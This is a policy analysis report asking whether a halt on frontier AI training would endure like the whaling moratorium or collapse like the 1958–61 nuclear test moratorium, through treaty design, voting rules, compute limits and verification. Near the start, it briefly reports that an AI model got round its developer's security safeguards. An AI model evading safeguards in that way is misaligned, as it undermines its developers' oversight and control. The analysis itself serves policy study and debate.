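# Would a halt on frontier AI training last like the whaling moratorium or collapse like the 1958–1961 nuclear test moratorium?

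## What would it mean for an AI halt to ossify or to unravel?

A moratorium is an agreed or declared suspension of an activity, presented as temporary. Two well-known twentieth-century moratoria had opposite fates. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which member governments set limits on whale hunting, voted 25 to 7 to pause commercial whaling from the 1985/86 season. The members undertook to assess the effects of the pause "by 1990 at the latest" (*Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*). In 1998 they again left the commercial catch limits at zero (International Whaling Commission, *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, 1998), and the ban is still in force in 2026.

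The nuclear test moratorium was far shorter. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished its most intensive test series to date, announced it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. In August President Eisenhower said the United States would suspend its tests for a year once talks on a permanent ban began. The suspension lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Then the Soviet Union broke it with a long series of tests, and President Kennedy ordered American tests to resume.

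In late 2026, it is a practical question whether a halt on training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, would last like the whaling moratorium or collapse like the nuclear test moratorium. Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January, and that its rival OpenAI delayed training in September after a model got round its security safeguards. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to reach a deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

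### One halt, from start to finish

A capability-triggered halt stops the training of more capable AI models once the responsible people find that a model has reached a stated level of ability, called the capability trigger. The halt ends when stated conditions hold.

Company leaders have proposed milder versions of the idea. In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), the company's leaders ask developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, thought this amounted to having no limits at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours slowing down but calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does support blocking the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without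 matching gains in safety. Lifland (2026) quotes and criticises this position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

If the United States and China went further and signed a full capability-triggered halt in 2027, their negotiators would first have to write the trigger. Suppose they settled on a model that can do most of an AI researcher's work unaided, and attached a set of tests. Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, that nobody has yet specified capability levels in a way that holds up against people who want to game the specification.

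If a company trained a model in 2028 that passed most of the tests, the evaluators might report that it had reached the trigger and the company might disagree, much as people already argue over whether existing models have crossed such lines. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects disputes like this to go badly under a related scheme, in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its argument for a model's safety unconvincing. He writes that auditors have no mature science for judging such arguments and that the pressure to continue would be large. He adds that the scheme gives companies a reason to avoid tests in which a model might misbehave.

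In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the halt should start before anyone has trained a model with dangerous abilities, rather than wait for a trigger. They argue this because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire such abilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe to do so.

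Suppose the evaluators' finding stands and training above a limit stops. Inspectors cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so the limit has to be set on something they can count in advance, usually compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about four times the upper limit.

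Finke calls a condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and a condition for ending the agreement a termination condition. Scher and colleagues suggest that before resuming, leaders might wait for a years-long record of success in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Those conditions bear directly on the danger, but rival governments could argue about them for years. A fixed date leaves no doubt about when it has arrived, but its arrival is no evidence that training has become safe. As a compromise, Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation drafts the relaxation conditions. If the parties cannot agree on the draft, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

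Whether a halt lasts depends largely on what happens if its members can't agree on what to do next. The whaling text set catch limits at zero for 1986 "and thereafter", so members who wanted to hunt again had to get the text changed. Eisenhower's nuclear test suspension was for one year, and he had to make a new decision to extend it. In 1959 he added two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, Time reported.

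In 2033, the last stage of the imaginary halt, the two governments decide whether to raise the limit. Even if they formally decide to resume training, it might not come back. On the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on the momentum of investment, which a pause would destroy and which is hard to rebuild.

### Three endings

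A halt ossifies if it stays in force by default, whether or not anyone has met the original conditions for ending it. For example, experts might report good progress in 2033, but the limit would stay in place because one government accepted the report and the other rejected it. A halt unravels if it ends because parties leave or break it without agreeing that it has served its purpose. For example, one government might find a hidden data centre abroad and tell its own companies to resume training. Otherwise, the parties that imposed the halt lift it by decision, usually with new rules in its place, such as licences for large training runs.

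An ossified halt can still be useful. If the danger persists, a halt that needs no renewal keeps protecting people even if attention lapses or diplomacy goes badly for a year. A few people want something close to this from the start, and Finke cites a proposal that humanity should never develop certain levels of AI capability.

Most advocates of a halt want it to end by a deliberate decision. A permanent ban would give up the benefits of the activity, and a government that hopes for those benefits will sign more readily if the halt can be lifted. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* describes the 1982 decision as a pause, worded so that members might set catch limits above zero once the science improved. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, though they concede that it might fail sooner.

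Governments seldom write that kind of ending into the text. Finke reviewed the main arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole arrangement. The drafters mostly provided for individual states to leave early.

### A rule on paper and a rule in practice

Whether a rule remains in force and whether people obey it are separate matters, and they can come apart in either direction.

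| | All parties hold back | Some parties do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule in force** | American, Soviet and British nuclear testing in 1959 | Biological weapons since the 1970s |
| **No rule in force** | American nuclear testing in 1960 | American and Soviet nuclear testing from September 1961 |

No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, Finke notes, yet Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that his country had violated it. In a less dramatic case of neglect, only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted new reports on their emission targets by September 2025, though the reports were due in February. By contrast, Eisenhower's pledge not to test nuclear weapons expired at the end of 1959, but the United States did not test again until the Soviet Union had done so.

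An AI halt could likewise stay on the books while one government ran a secret project, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. It could also lose its effect even if everyone obeyed. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the legal limit could produce a model as capable as one that would have taken 27 times as much compute when the halt began. Partly for this reason, Finke accepts that a cap on compute would not by itself pause AI progress. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods too, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, includes the same restriction in its plan. The restriction makes the halt more effective, but the parties also have to police it.

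### Five factors that could decide the ending

The first candidate is how much a party gives up by complying. If parties give up little, a moratorium should be more likely to last, because few people gain much by attacking it. Verifiability, or how reliably and how soon others can tell whether a party is complying, should also help, since a government that can see its rivals holding back has less reason to resume out of fear.

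Security stakes are how much a government believes its military safety depends on the activity. High stakes should make unravelling more likely, because few governments will rest their survival on a rival's promise. The defection payoff is what a party gains by leaving or breaking the restraint while others still keep it. A large payoff should also make unravelling more likely, especially when the gain arrives before anyone else can catch up.

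Finally, domestic coalitions are the groups within a country that press for a restraint to continue or end. They should push towards the outcome the better-organised side wants, because defying that side hurts leaders politically at home. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes the test moratorium as fragile from the beginning, with the nuclear-weapons establishments pressing hard to resume testing.

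Several of these factors can have opposite effects. A restraint that demands little is easy to keep, but it may also ossify, because hardly anyone loses enough to campaign for its removal. Verification can reassure one side and alarm the other. The Soviet Union feared that on-site inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its count of deliverable weapons, according to the JFK Library. Fear of a rival drives governments out of agreements, but they may stay if they fear the technology itself. Finke attributes states' acceptance of international nuclear inspections, which were unprecedented at the time, to a strong belief that nuclear war threatened everyone.

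### What a few cases can and cannot prove

If each of the five factors could only be high or low, there would be 32 combinations. Whaling and nuclear testing cover two of them, and even a dozen cases would leave at least 20 without an example. When two moratoria differ on several factors, comparing them cannot by itself show which difference mattered.

The two moratoria also differ in other ways. Dozens of governments vote on whaling in a standing commission, whereas three governments stopped nuclear testing through parallel pledges. The whaling limits continue unless members change them, while Eisenhower's pledge would lapse unless he renewed it. Any of these differences might explain the outcomes as well as the five factors do. The cases people remember are probably also a biased sample, since a moratorium that governments lifted on schedule makes less of a story.

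A few cases can still be informative. One moratorium that lasts for decades and one that collapses are enough to show that such restraints neither always collapse nor always last. Records from the time can also show whether officials had a suspected cause in mind when they acted, which is better evidence than a correlation across two or three examples.

The speed of AI development is one reason for caution in applying this lesson to AI. Finke contrasts its exponential pace with the slow, roughly linear loss of atmospheric ozone, which gave governments time to start with a commitment to research, in a 1985 convention, and leave binding limits for later.

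## Why has the whaling moratorium lasted?

The ban on commercial whaling is a single paragraph in the Schedule, an annex to the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling. The leading whaling nations agreed the convention in 1946 to conserve whale stocks and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry". It set up the International Whaling Commission, where each member government has a vote. The Schedule contains the detailed rules, such as protected species, hunting seasons and catch limits. It is legally binding, and members can amend it at their meetings without renegotiating the treaty, according to the research institute IISD's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) on that year's commission meeting.

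The 1982 vote added paragraph 10(e) to the Schedule. Its first sentence sets a zero catch limit from the 1985/86 season on the open sea and the 1986 season along the coasts "and thereafter", which gave whalers more than three years to wind down. In the second sentence, members undertook to carry out the 1990 assessment and to "consider modification of this provision and the establishment of other catch limits". The zero limit therefore stays in force without further action unless governments agree to change it.

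### The three-quarters rule

Members can change the Schedule only with three-quarters of the votes cast. An ordinary resolution needs a simple majority but cannot change a catch limit. In 1982, 32 governments voted for or against the ban, so it needed 24 votes, and it got 25.

The voting threshold has helped keep the ban in place ever since. In 2024, 57 governments had voting rights. If all of them had voted on lifting the ban, any 15 could have blocked the change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be adopted* (2026) would have the European Union take a single position at the next three meetings, which should make it easier to hold together a blocking group of that size.

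The rule also works against conservationists, because it protects whatever the Schedule already contains. Brazil and other countries have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since 1998. In 2024 their proposal won 40 votes to 14, or 74 per cent, and one fewer vote against would have been enough. Kämmerer (2026), in *Blog zur IWC-Tagung 2026*, written for the German campaign group Pro Wildlife, describes this as a failure by a single vote. taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) reported that the proposal fell short again in October 2026.

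The word "thereafter" matters as much as the threshold because it means supporters of the ban never have to win another vote. Indigenous hunters, whom the commission allows to take whales for food and cultural reasons, have had less security because their quotas expire. In 2012 the members approved quotas for several Indigenous hunts, but they did not approve new quotas for Greenland's until 2014. If the zero limit on commercial whaling had also carried an expiry date, its supporters would have needed three-quarters of the votes to renew it each time, and in 2006 they could not get half.

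### The attempts to lift it

The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee missed the deadline for the promised review but took the work seriously, spending more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a method for setting safe catches. According to the commission, scientists had struggled to supply the data the previous method required, so the committee designed the new one around data it could realistically expect to get. The new method sets the catch limit for any whale population at zero until evidence shows that hunters could safely take some. The commission's members accepted the procedure in 1994.

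But they had also agreed that nobody would use it until an inspection and observation scheme was in place to check that whalers kept to their limits. They had good reason to be cautious, because in the decades before the ban, whalers had hunted illegally and misreported their catches on a large scale, and the commission had no power to punish them.

Negotiators found it harder to agree on the scheme than on the science. By 2001 they still had to settle how many international observers to put on ships, how to track the vessels, how quickly whalers should report each kill, who should keep a DNA register of dead whales, and who would pay. In 2004 the commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, offered a package that included inspectors and observers on boats where practical, national DNA registers, an initial period of perhaps five years in which whalers could hunt only in national waters,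 and a fixed date for paragraph 10(e) to lapse.

Some governments thought the proposal was a good basis for a deal. Others found its checks too weak, and there were also objections to linking the inspection scheme to the end of the ban at all. Better inspections could satisfy the governments that wanted stronger checks, but they would not resolve the objections to the link. In 2005 Japan proposed its own version, which would have lifted the moratorium, and it lost by 23 votes to 29. By 2007 the commission had recognised that the talks were at an impasse.

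The members of the International Whaling Commission stopped commercial whaling without a new inspection scheme, then made such a scheme a condition for resuming it. Disagreements about how to catch cheats therefore prolonged the ban.

Pro-whaling governments won one vote in these years, at the 2006 meeting in St Kitts, where they passed a declaration calling the moratorium "no longer necessary" by 33 votes to 32. According to Scoop's *Japan seize majority at whaling commission*, this was their first majority in a quarter of a century. But a declaration could not amend the Schedule, and at the same meeting members again rejected Japan's request to let its coastal communities take 150 minke whales a year.

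The most serious attempt at a compromise came in 2010. Joji Morishita, a Japanese fisheries official who has also represented Japan at the commission, sets out the terms in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (2013). The commission would have accepted and supervised the existing hunts for ten years, which Morishita describes as a gain on principle for the whaling governments. In return, those governments would have given their opponents a substantial cut in the number of whales killed. Paragraph 10(e), which contains the moratorium, would have stayed in the Schedule throughout.

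He blames the compromise's failure on Australia's hard line and on campaigners who told the public that the deal would lift the ban. IISD records wider disagreements, including over catch limits, sanctuaries, trade and scientific whaling. Japan said a main stumbling block was the demand that it stop whaling in the Antarctic. By that account, the compromise also failed because Japan would not give up its Antarctic hunt, and public misunderstanding was only part of the reason.

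In 2018 Japan tried again to reopen commercial hunting of species whose populations had reached sustainable levels. Its proposal lost by 41 votes to 27, The Canary's *A big win for whales as a bid to resume commercial whaling* (2018) reported. Japan left the commission the following year.

Since then Antigua and Barbuda has led the effort. In 2024 it withdrew a draft resolution aimed at lifting the moratorium, while the members passed a European resolution supporting the ban. It submitted another draft in 2026, co-sponsored by Palau, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia and Togo. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that this draft was also withdrawn, on the last day of the meeting in Hobart, Tasmania. The conservation group OceanCare, in *IWC70*, attributes the withdrawal to heavy opposition from other members and says that Antigua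 and Barbuda then tried and failed to block the commission's budget.

| Year | Proposal | Majority needed | For–against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Set commercial catch limits at zero | Three-quarters | 25–7 | 78% | Passed |
| 2005 | Adopt Japan's inspection scheme and lift the ban | Three-quarters | 23–29 | 44% | Failed |
| 2006 | Declare the ban "no longer necessary" | Simple | 33–32 | 51% | Passed |
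| 2018 | Reopen commercial whaling of recovered species | Three-quarters | 27–41 | 40% | Failed |
| 2024 | Support the continuation of the ban | Simple | 37–12 | 76% | Passed |
| 2024 | Create a South Atlantic sanctuary | Three-quarters | 40–14 | 74% | Failed |

These votes suggest that the three-quarters rule mattered less than its reputation implies. Japan's proposals of 2005 and 2018 would also have failed under a simple-majority rule. Opponents of the ban outvoted its supporters only in 2006, by one vote, on a statement of opinion. Still, both sides knew the rule. If a bare majority could have reopened whaling, both would probably have worked much harder to recruit new members, and the counts might have been different.

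### Did the members promise to end it?

Morishita argues that most people misunderstand the moratorium. He sees it as an ordinary resource management measure, like those fisheries officials use when they lack good data and need to stop the catch and count the animals before setting a new limit. He points out that paragraph 10(e) contains no permanent prohibition. He thinks the members knew how to write one, because in 1994 they banned commercial whaling in the Southern Ocean Sanctuary "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales there.

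The negotiating record supports him. In 1974 the American commissioner asked for a ten-year moratorium because the data on whale stocks were so uncertain. Britain's delegation said in 1981 that it had in mind "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". At the decisive meeting in 1982, Spain, which still had a whaling industry, described the measure it supported as a temporary interruption. St Lucia, which is now among the countries trying to undo the moratorium, called it a proposal on catch limits rather than a total ban. If those two governments had voted no, the count would have been 23 to 9, short of the required three-quarters. They might have voted for a permanent ban anyway, but the promise of a review plausibly helped the measure pass.

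Morishita also rejects the idea that whales in general are endangered. He quotes the commission's website, which at the time listed only two species of large whale as in danger of extinction. It also estimated that there were several hundred thousand Antarctic minke whales. He accepts that some populations, such as Antarctic blue whales, remain very small. He thinks it unfair that Indigenous Alaskans may sell crafts made from whale parts to tourists while Japan's old whaling towns may not sell minke meat.

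The conservation reading starts from the same paragraph, in which the members undertook to assess the stocks and to "consider" other limits, which did not oblige them to change the limits. Morishita says that the provision requires catch limits other than zero, but this goes further than its wording. Britain's delegation had also said in 1979 that whaling should resume only if both stocks and killing methods improved, so the size of the stocks was never every member's only concern.

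Conservationists can also cite the decades before 1982, when the commission set catch limits too high for many whale populations to sustain. Even a sound formula for setting limits would do little good if whalers ignored them, and the inspection scheme that might prevent this does not exist. At the 2024 meeting OceanCare, speaking for 17 organisations, said that the governments wanting to revive whaling were unwilling to pay for the years of monitoring and control it would need.

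Although Morishita makes the stronger case about what many supporters said in 1982, the conservationists are more persuasive about what the members bound themselves to do. Antigua and Barbuda complained in 2024 that the commission had never completed the review, but the Schedule contains no remedy for that failure, so the moratorium has become entrenched.

### How the whaling countries got round it

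A member that objects in time to a change in the Schedule is not bound by it. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan followed under pressure from the United States, which threatened to shut Japanese fleets out of valuable American fishing grounds. American law also allowed trade sanctions against countries that undermined conservation agreements, and Presidents Reagan, Clinton and George W. Bush considered using them against Japan.

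Under this pressure, Japan dropped its objection in 1987, but it at once announced that it would hunt hundreds of whales a year in the Antarctic for research. The convention lets any government issue permits for scientific whaling and requires whalers to process the carcasses as far as possible. Japan took the processing requirement as permission to sell the meat. In 2014, in a case brought by Australia, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's scientific aims did not justify the number of whales it was killing. Japan announced a new Antarctic whaling programme the next year.

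Alongside the research hunts, Japan kept asking for a small legal quota for its coastal whaling towns. It offered at various times to give the meat away, to fix its price and to put tracking devices on the boats. By 2016 members of the International Whaling Commission had voted down 17 such requests. In 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It also stopped hunting in the Southern Ocean, according to the Australian Government's *Japan to exit from International Whaling Commission and cease Southern Ocean whaling*.

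Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland, which had not objected in 1982, left the commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that exempts it from paragraph 10(e), and resumed commercial hunting in 2006.

All this whaling is small by historical standards. Hunters killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. Since the moratorium took effect, Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed more than 45,000, an average of roughly 1,100 a year. Norway set a quota of 1,641 minke whales for 2026, though its whalers tend to catch far fewer, according to Inside Climate News' *Norway Reopens Annual Whale Hunt Despite Pressure to End Commercial Whaling*. Icelandic whalers had taken 80 fin whales of a permitted 150 by 9 September, according to AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026).

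The moratorium did not cause all of that fall. The commission began protecting the most depleted species in 1966, and by 1982 whalers had already killed off much of the whale population they once hunted.

### Which causes mattered most?

Paragraph 10(e) is still in the Schedule because removing it requires a three-quarters vote, but that doesn't explain why so few governments have exempted themselves from it. Any member may leave the convention, as Japan did, or leave and rejoin with a reservation, as Iceland did. If whaling had mattered greatly to 20 or 30 countries, the ban would have stayed in the Schedule while hardly anyone obeyed it.

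Most members must have given up little by keeping the ban, since only about nine of them still had a commercial whaling industry in 1982. In 1981, Britain's delegation acknowledged that "other countries" had a legitimate commercial interest in whaling, which implied that Britain had none. Most of the governments that voted for zero catches had no whaling industry to lose. Of the countries that did have one, Brazil, Spain, South Korea and the Philippines stopped whaling and did not resume.

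The whaling industry kept shrinking after the vote. In 2024, opponents of repeal cited low global demand for whale meat, and Iceland is down to one whaling company. The case for the ban also changed. Its supporters in the 1970s wanted time to fill gaps in the science, but the members who backed the 2024 resolution described the ban partly as a precaution against growing threats to whales from all kinds of human activity, an argument that a better count of minke whales cannot settle.

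Whales also have no military value, so no country's security depends on how many whales others catch. When Norway resumed whaling in 1993, no government had to follow to protect itself, whereas the United States believed it had to resume nuclear testing when the Soviet Union did in 1961. The closest thing to a chain reaction was commercial. South Korea said in 1994 that it would ask for a coastal quota if the commission gave Japan one. This was hardly a threat to leave, and it gave the other members a reason to refuse Japan's request.

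The fact that whaling ships are easy to see is probably only a small part of why the moratorium has lasted. Before 1982, whalers under-reported their catches for decades even though everyone knew which ships were whaling. A total ban is easier to police than a quota, because an inspector who finds a commercial whaling ship at work doesn't need to know how many whales it has killed. Visibility has probably helped in that way, but it has mattered little since the ban, because the countries that still hunt do so openly, under exemptions or outside the treaty.

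Public feeling is harder to measure, though both supporters and opponents of whaling think it was powerful. Morishita calls the moratorium a "sacred cause" for the anti-whaling movement and holds that public perceptions of it made the 2010 compromise very difficult, if not impossible. An Australian or British government that agreed to reopen whaling could expect opposition from voters and little support. In Norway and Japan, organised interests favoured whaling, and those governments kept hunting. American trade pressure gave public feeling in the United States some influence over whaling countries, but it changed the legal basis of Japan's hunt more than the hunt itself.

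The moratorium therefore seems to have lasted mainly because most governments had little at stake. The voting rule and the word "thereafter" kept it in force without any effort from them, even in 2006, the one year when its supporters were outnumbered. One case is not enough to show how well the same wording would hold against a large industry or a frightened defence ministry.

### Did the exits and exemptions help?

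The right to object let the governments that most wanted to keep whaling do so without destroying the treaty. Norway can hunt legally whether or not the ban is ever lifted, so it has less reason to fight for repeal. Without that right, Norway might have left the treaty, as Iceland did in 1992.

Japan's exit may have helped even more. For decades it was the most persistent opponent of the ban, and it now attends only as an observer. When the members voted to support the moratorium in 2024, Norway was the only whaling country to vote against it. Iceland abstained and Japan had no vote, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*. Losing a rich and determined sponsor probably hurt the pro-whaling side more than losing one vote, since that side fell 24 votes short of the threshold in 2018. By leaving, Japan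 also gave up the Antarctic hunt that had been an obstacle to a deal in 2010.

These ways around the moratorium have left some whales unprotected. Japan, now outside the commission, has started hunting fin whales in the North Pacific, a population that the Scientific Committee last assessed in 1975. The European Union proposed the 2024 resolution in response to what it called a significant expansion of commercial whaling. Iceland also set an awkward precedent by rejoining the commission with an exemption, since any member could in principle leave and do the same. A rule with this many ways out lasts only while few governments want to use them.

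The exemptions seem to have helped the moratorium survive as a rule while making it less complete in practice. Exempt countries can also still choose to stop whaling. Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 that could ban whaling permanently, AsiaOne reports. The government has a majority in parliament and does not need a commission vote to stop whaling.

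## Why did the 1958–1961 test moratorium collapse?

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested many of their nuclear weapons in the open air, and the fallout frightened people far from the test sites. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with almost twice the force its designers expected, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Eisenhower complained to his advisers that year that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

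President Eisenhower was interested in a halt, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would suspend its own tests, which forced him to respond. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists from both sides should first study whether anyone could police a ban.

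### A halt without an agreement

The scientists finished their report in Geneva on 21 August 1958, and the next day Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for one year. *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (Eisenhower, 1958) made the offer conditional on the Soviet Union not resuming its tests. He would extend the suspension a year at a time as part of a later agreement, if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

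Khrushchev agreed to open talks on 31 October but not to a moratorium, according to the foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985), a history by a physicist who had helped to run the American tests. All three countries hurried through a last round of explosions that autumn, and the Soviet Union continued until 3 November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, declared that the Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer, but that it would hold off anyway "for the time being". Both sides stopped testing even though the American promise was no longer binding about a week after it took effect.

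Eisenhower's extension of the moratorium ran out at the end of 1959. That December, his senior officials met at the White House to discuss what to do next. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* shows that they disliked their options. Christian Herter, the secretary of state, wanted to continue the moratorium week by week in private while saying in public only that the United States had no present intention of testing. Vice President Richard Nixon worried that a week-by-week policy would become an indefinite moratorium. Gordon Gray, one of Eisenhower's advisers, asked whether the diplomatic calendar would ever allow a good time to resume testing, and warned that if it didn't, they would have an uncontrolled moratorium. In this report's terms, the officials feared that the restraint would ossify.

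On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce its intention first (*Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*). Five days later, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Khrushchev pledged that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western nations did. From then on, the moratorium rested only on these separate declarations. France, which had made no such promise, began testing in 1960.

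The negotiators came closest to a treaty that spring. They agreed in outline to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space, under water and, for larger explosions, underground, and to put a moratorium on smaller underground tests. The heads of government were to settle the remaining issues, the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium, at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance of a deal at the summit disappeared.

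### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A nuclear explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect. A deep underground explosion may trap its debris, leaving distant observers with little more than a tremor on a seismograph. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the weaker the bomb, the more earthquakes produce similar tremors.

In 1958, scientists at the Conference of Experts in Geneva concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a tremor was suspicious enough to send inspectors.

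The experts' estimate for underground tests rested largely on a single American explosion. In October 1958 the United States fired several more, in a series called HARDTACK II, and Air Force analysts concluded that earthquakes of the relevant size were more common and harder to tell from bombs than the experts had supposed. By late 1959 Time reported that seismographs could not accurately detect underground blasts below 20 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

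Eisenhower's science advisers published the gist of the new findings in January 1959. Soviet negotiators called the findings a diversion and insisted on working from the experts' report. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had warned Eisenhower that the Soviets would see the change as a breach of faith.

American analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists rightly challenged their figures. Burr and Montford note that the Air Force had classified the work so highly that several years passed before a re-evaluation found the mistake.

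Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California and opposed a test ban, raised another problem. If a country set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, the blast would have room to expand before it hit the rock, and less of its energy would spread as a tremor. This technique, which specialists called decoupling, could make a substantial explosion look like a tiny one.

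George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser by late 1959, estimated that a suitable hole would cost $20–50 million. He acknowledged that if decoupling worked, the system under discussion in Geneva would be inadequate whatever the experts agreed. But he doubted that the Soviet Union would go to such trouble, and pointed out that a country could also test a bomb behind the moon. Khrushchev, a former miner, told an American envoy in 1961 that decoupling was practically impossible.

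Herter argued that imperfect detection might be enough, because a government planning to cheat could not know exactly what its rivals would notice, and that uncertainty might deter it. His argument was sensible, but it did not satisfy conservative Republicans in the Senate, who insisted on an ironclad system.

The dispute then narrowed to the number of inspections each year.

| Period | American figure | Soviet figure |
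|---|---|---|
| Mid-1959 | 100 under discussion | "No large number" |
| 1960 to mid-1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 20 | None |
| End of 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The figure of 20 inspections came from the idea of inspecting a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By 1963 the numbers had little to do with seismology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the Soviet offer of three inspections and the American demand for seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. James Goodby, who worked on the American proposals, recalled in an interview for ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, that the Senate was unlikely to ratify a treaty with only three inspections. He thought the Americans might have come down to five if the Soviets had explained what an inspection team would be allowed to do, but the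 Soviets refused to discuss it.

Khrushchev regarded inspection as espionage, and he also worried that it would expose his exaggerated weapons count. His suspicion had some basis, because Eisenhower valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. At the December 1959 meeting, Gray wondered whether the best inspection system the United States could negotiate might be worth accepting even if it were useful mainly for intelligence.

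### The pressure to resume

John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the same meeting that about 80 per cent of the congressional committee on atomic energy wanted testing to resume in January. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, had already called publicly for underground tests, which he said would produce no fallout. Hubert Humphrey, a Democratic senator, wanted to extend the suspension for another year. Time reported that the halt had delayed a smaller warhead for the second generation of Minuteman, an intercontinental missile.

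The armed forces had other questions they could not answer without explosions. *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*, written by the defence secretary in 1959, describes plans for high-altitude tests to find out whether a nuclear blast would black out radar and radio. Preparing for them would have cost $30–40 million by October. McElroy put off most of the spending until he knew the outcome of the Geneva talks, which delayed the earliest date for a full overseas series to the spring of 1961.

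Some officials did not think testing was urgent. Kistiakowsky reported that an expert panel had found no immediate need for tests to complete the weapons then in development, though he admitted that the panel had not considered Soviet progress. Nixon judged that Eisenhower, who was about to return from a foreign tour as a kind of "prince of peace", could not order tests within 60 days unless the Soviets did something egregious.

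The panel did find one pressing problem: some American weapons might not be safe in an accident. A nuclear weapon uses ordinary explosive to squeeze uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. A well-designed weapon should produce no significant nuclear blast if a crash sets off that explosive at a single point. In June 1959, two designers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory warned that several weapons in or near the stockpile might not meet this standard.

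*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how the laboratory investigated without setting off a bomb. Its scientists combined a weapon's explosive with far less uranium or plutonium than a nuclear explosion needs and fired it underground. They repeated the experiment with slightly more nuclear material each time until they detected the beginnings of a chain reaction. From this they could work out how the real weapon would behave in an accident. McCone assured Eisenhower that none of these hydronuclear experiments would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved them in the last days of 1959, and the laboratory learned that they did not count as nuclear weapon tests under the moratorium.

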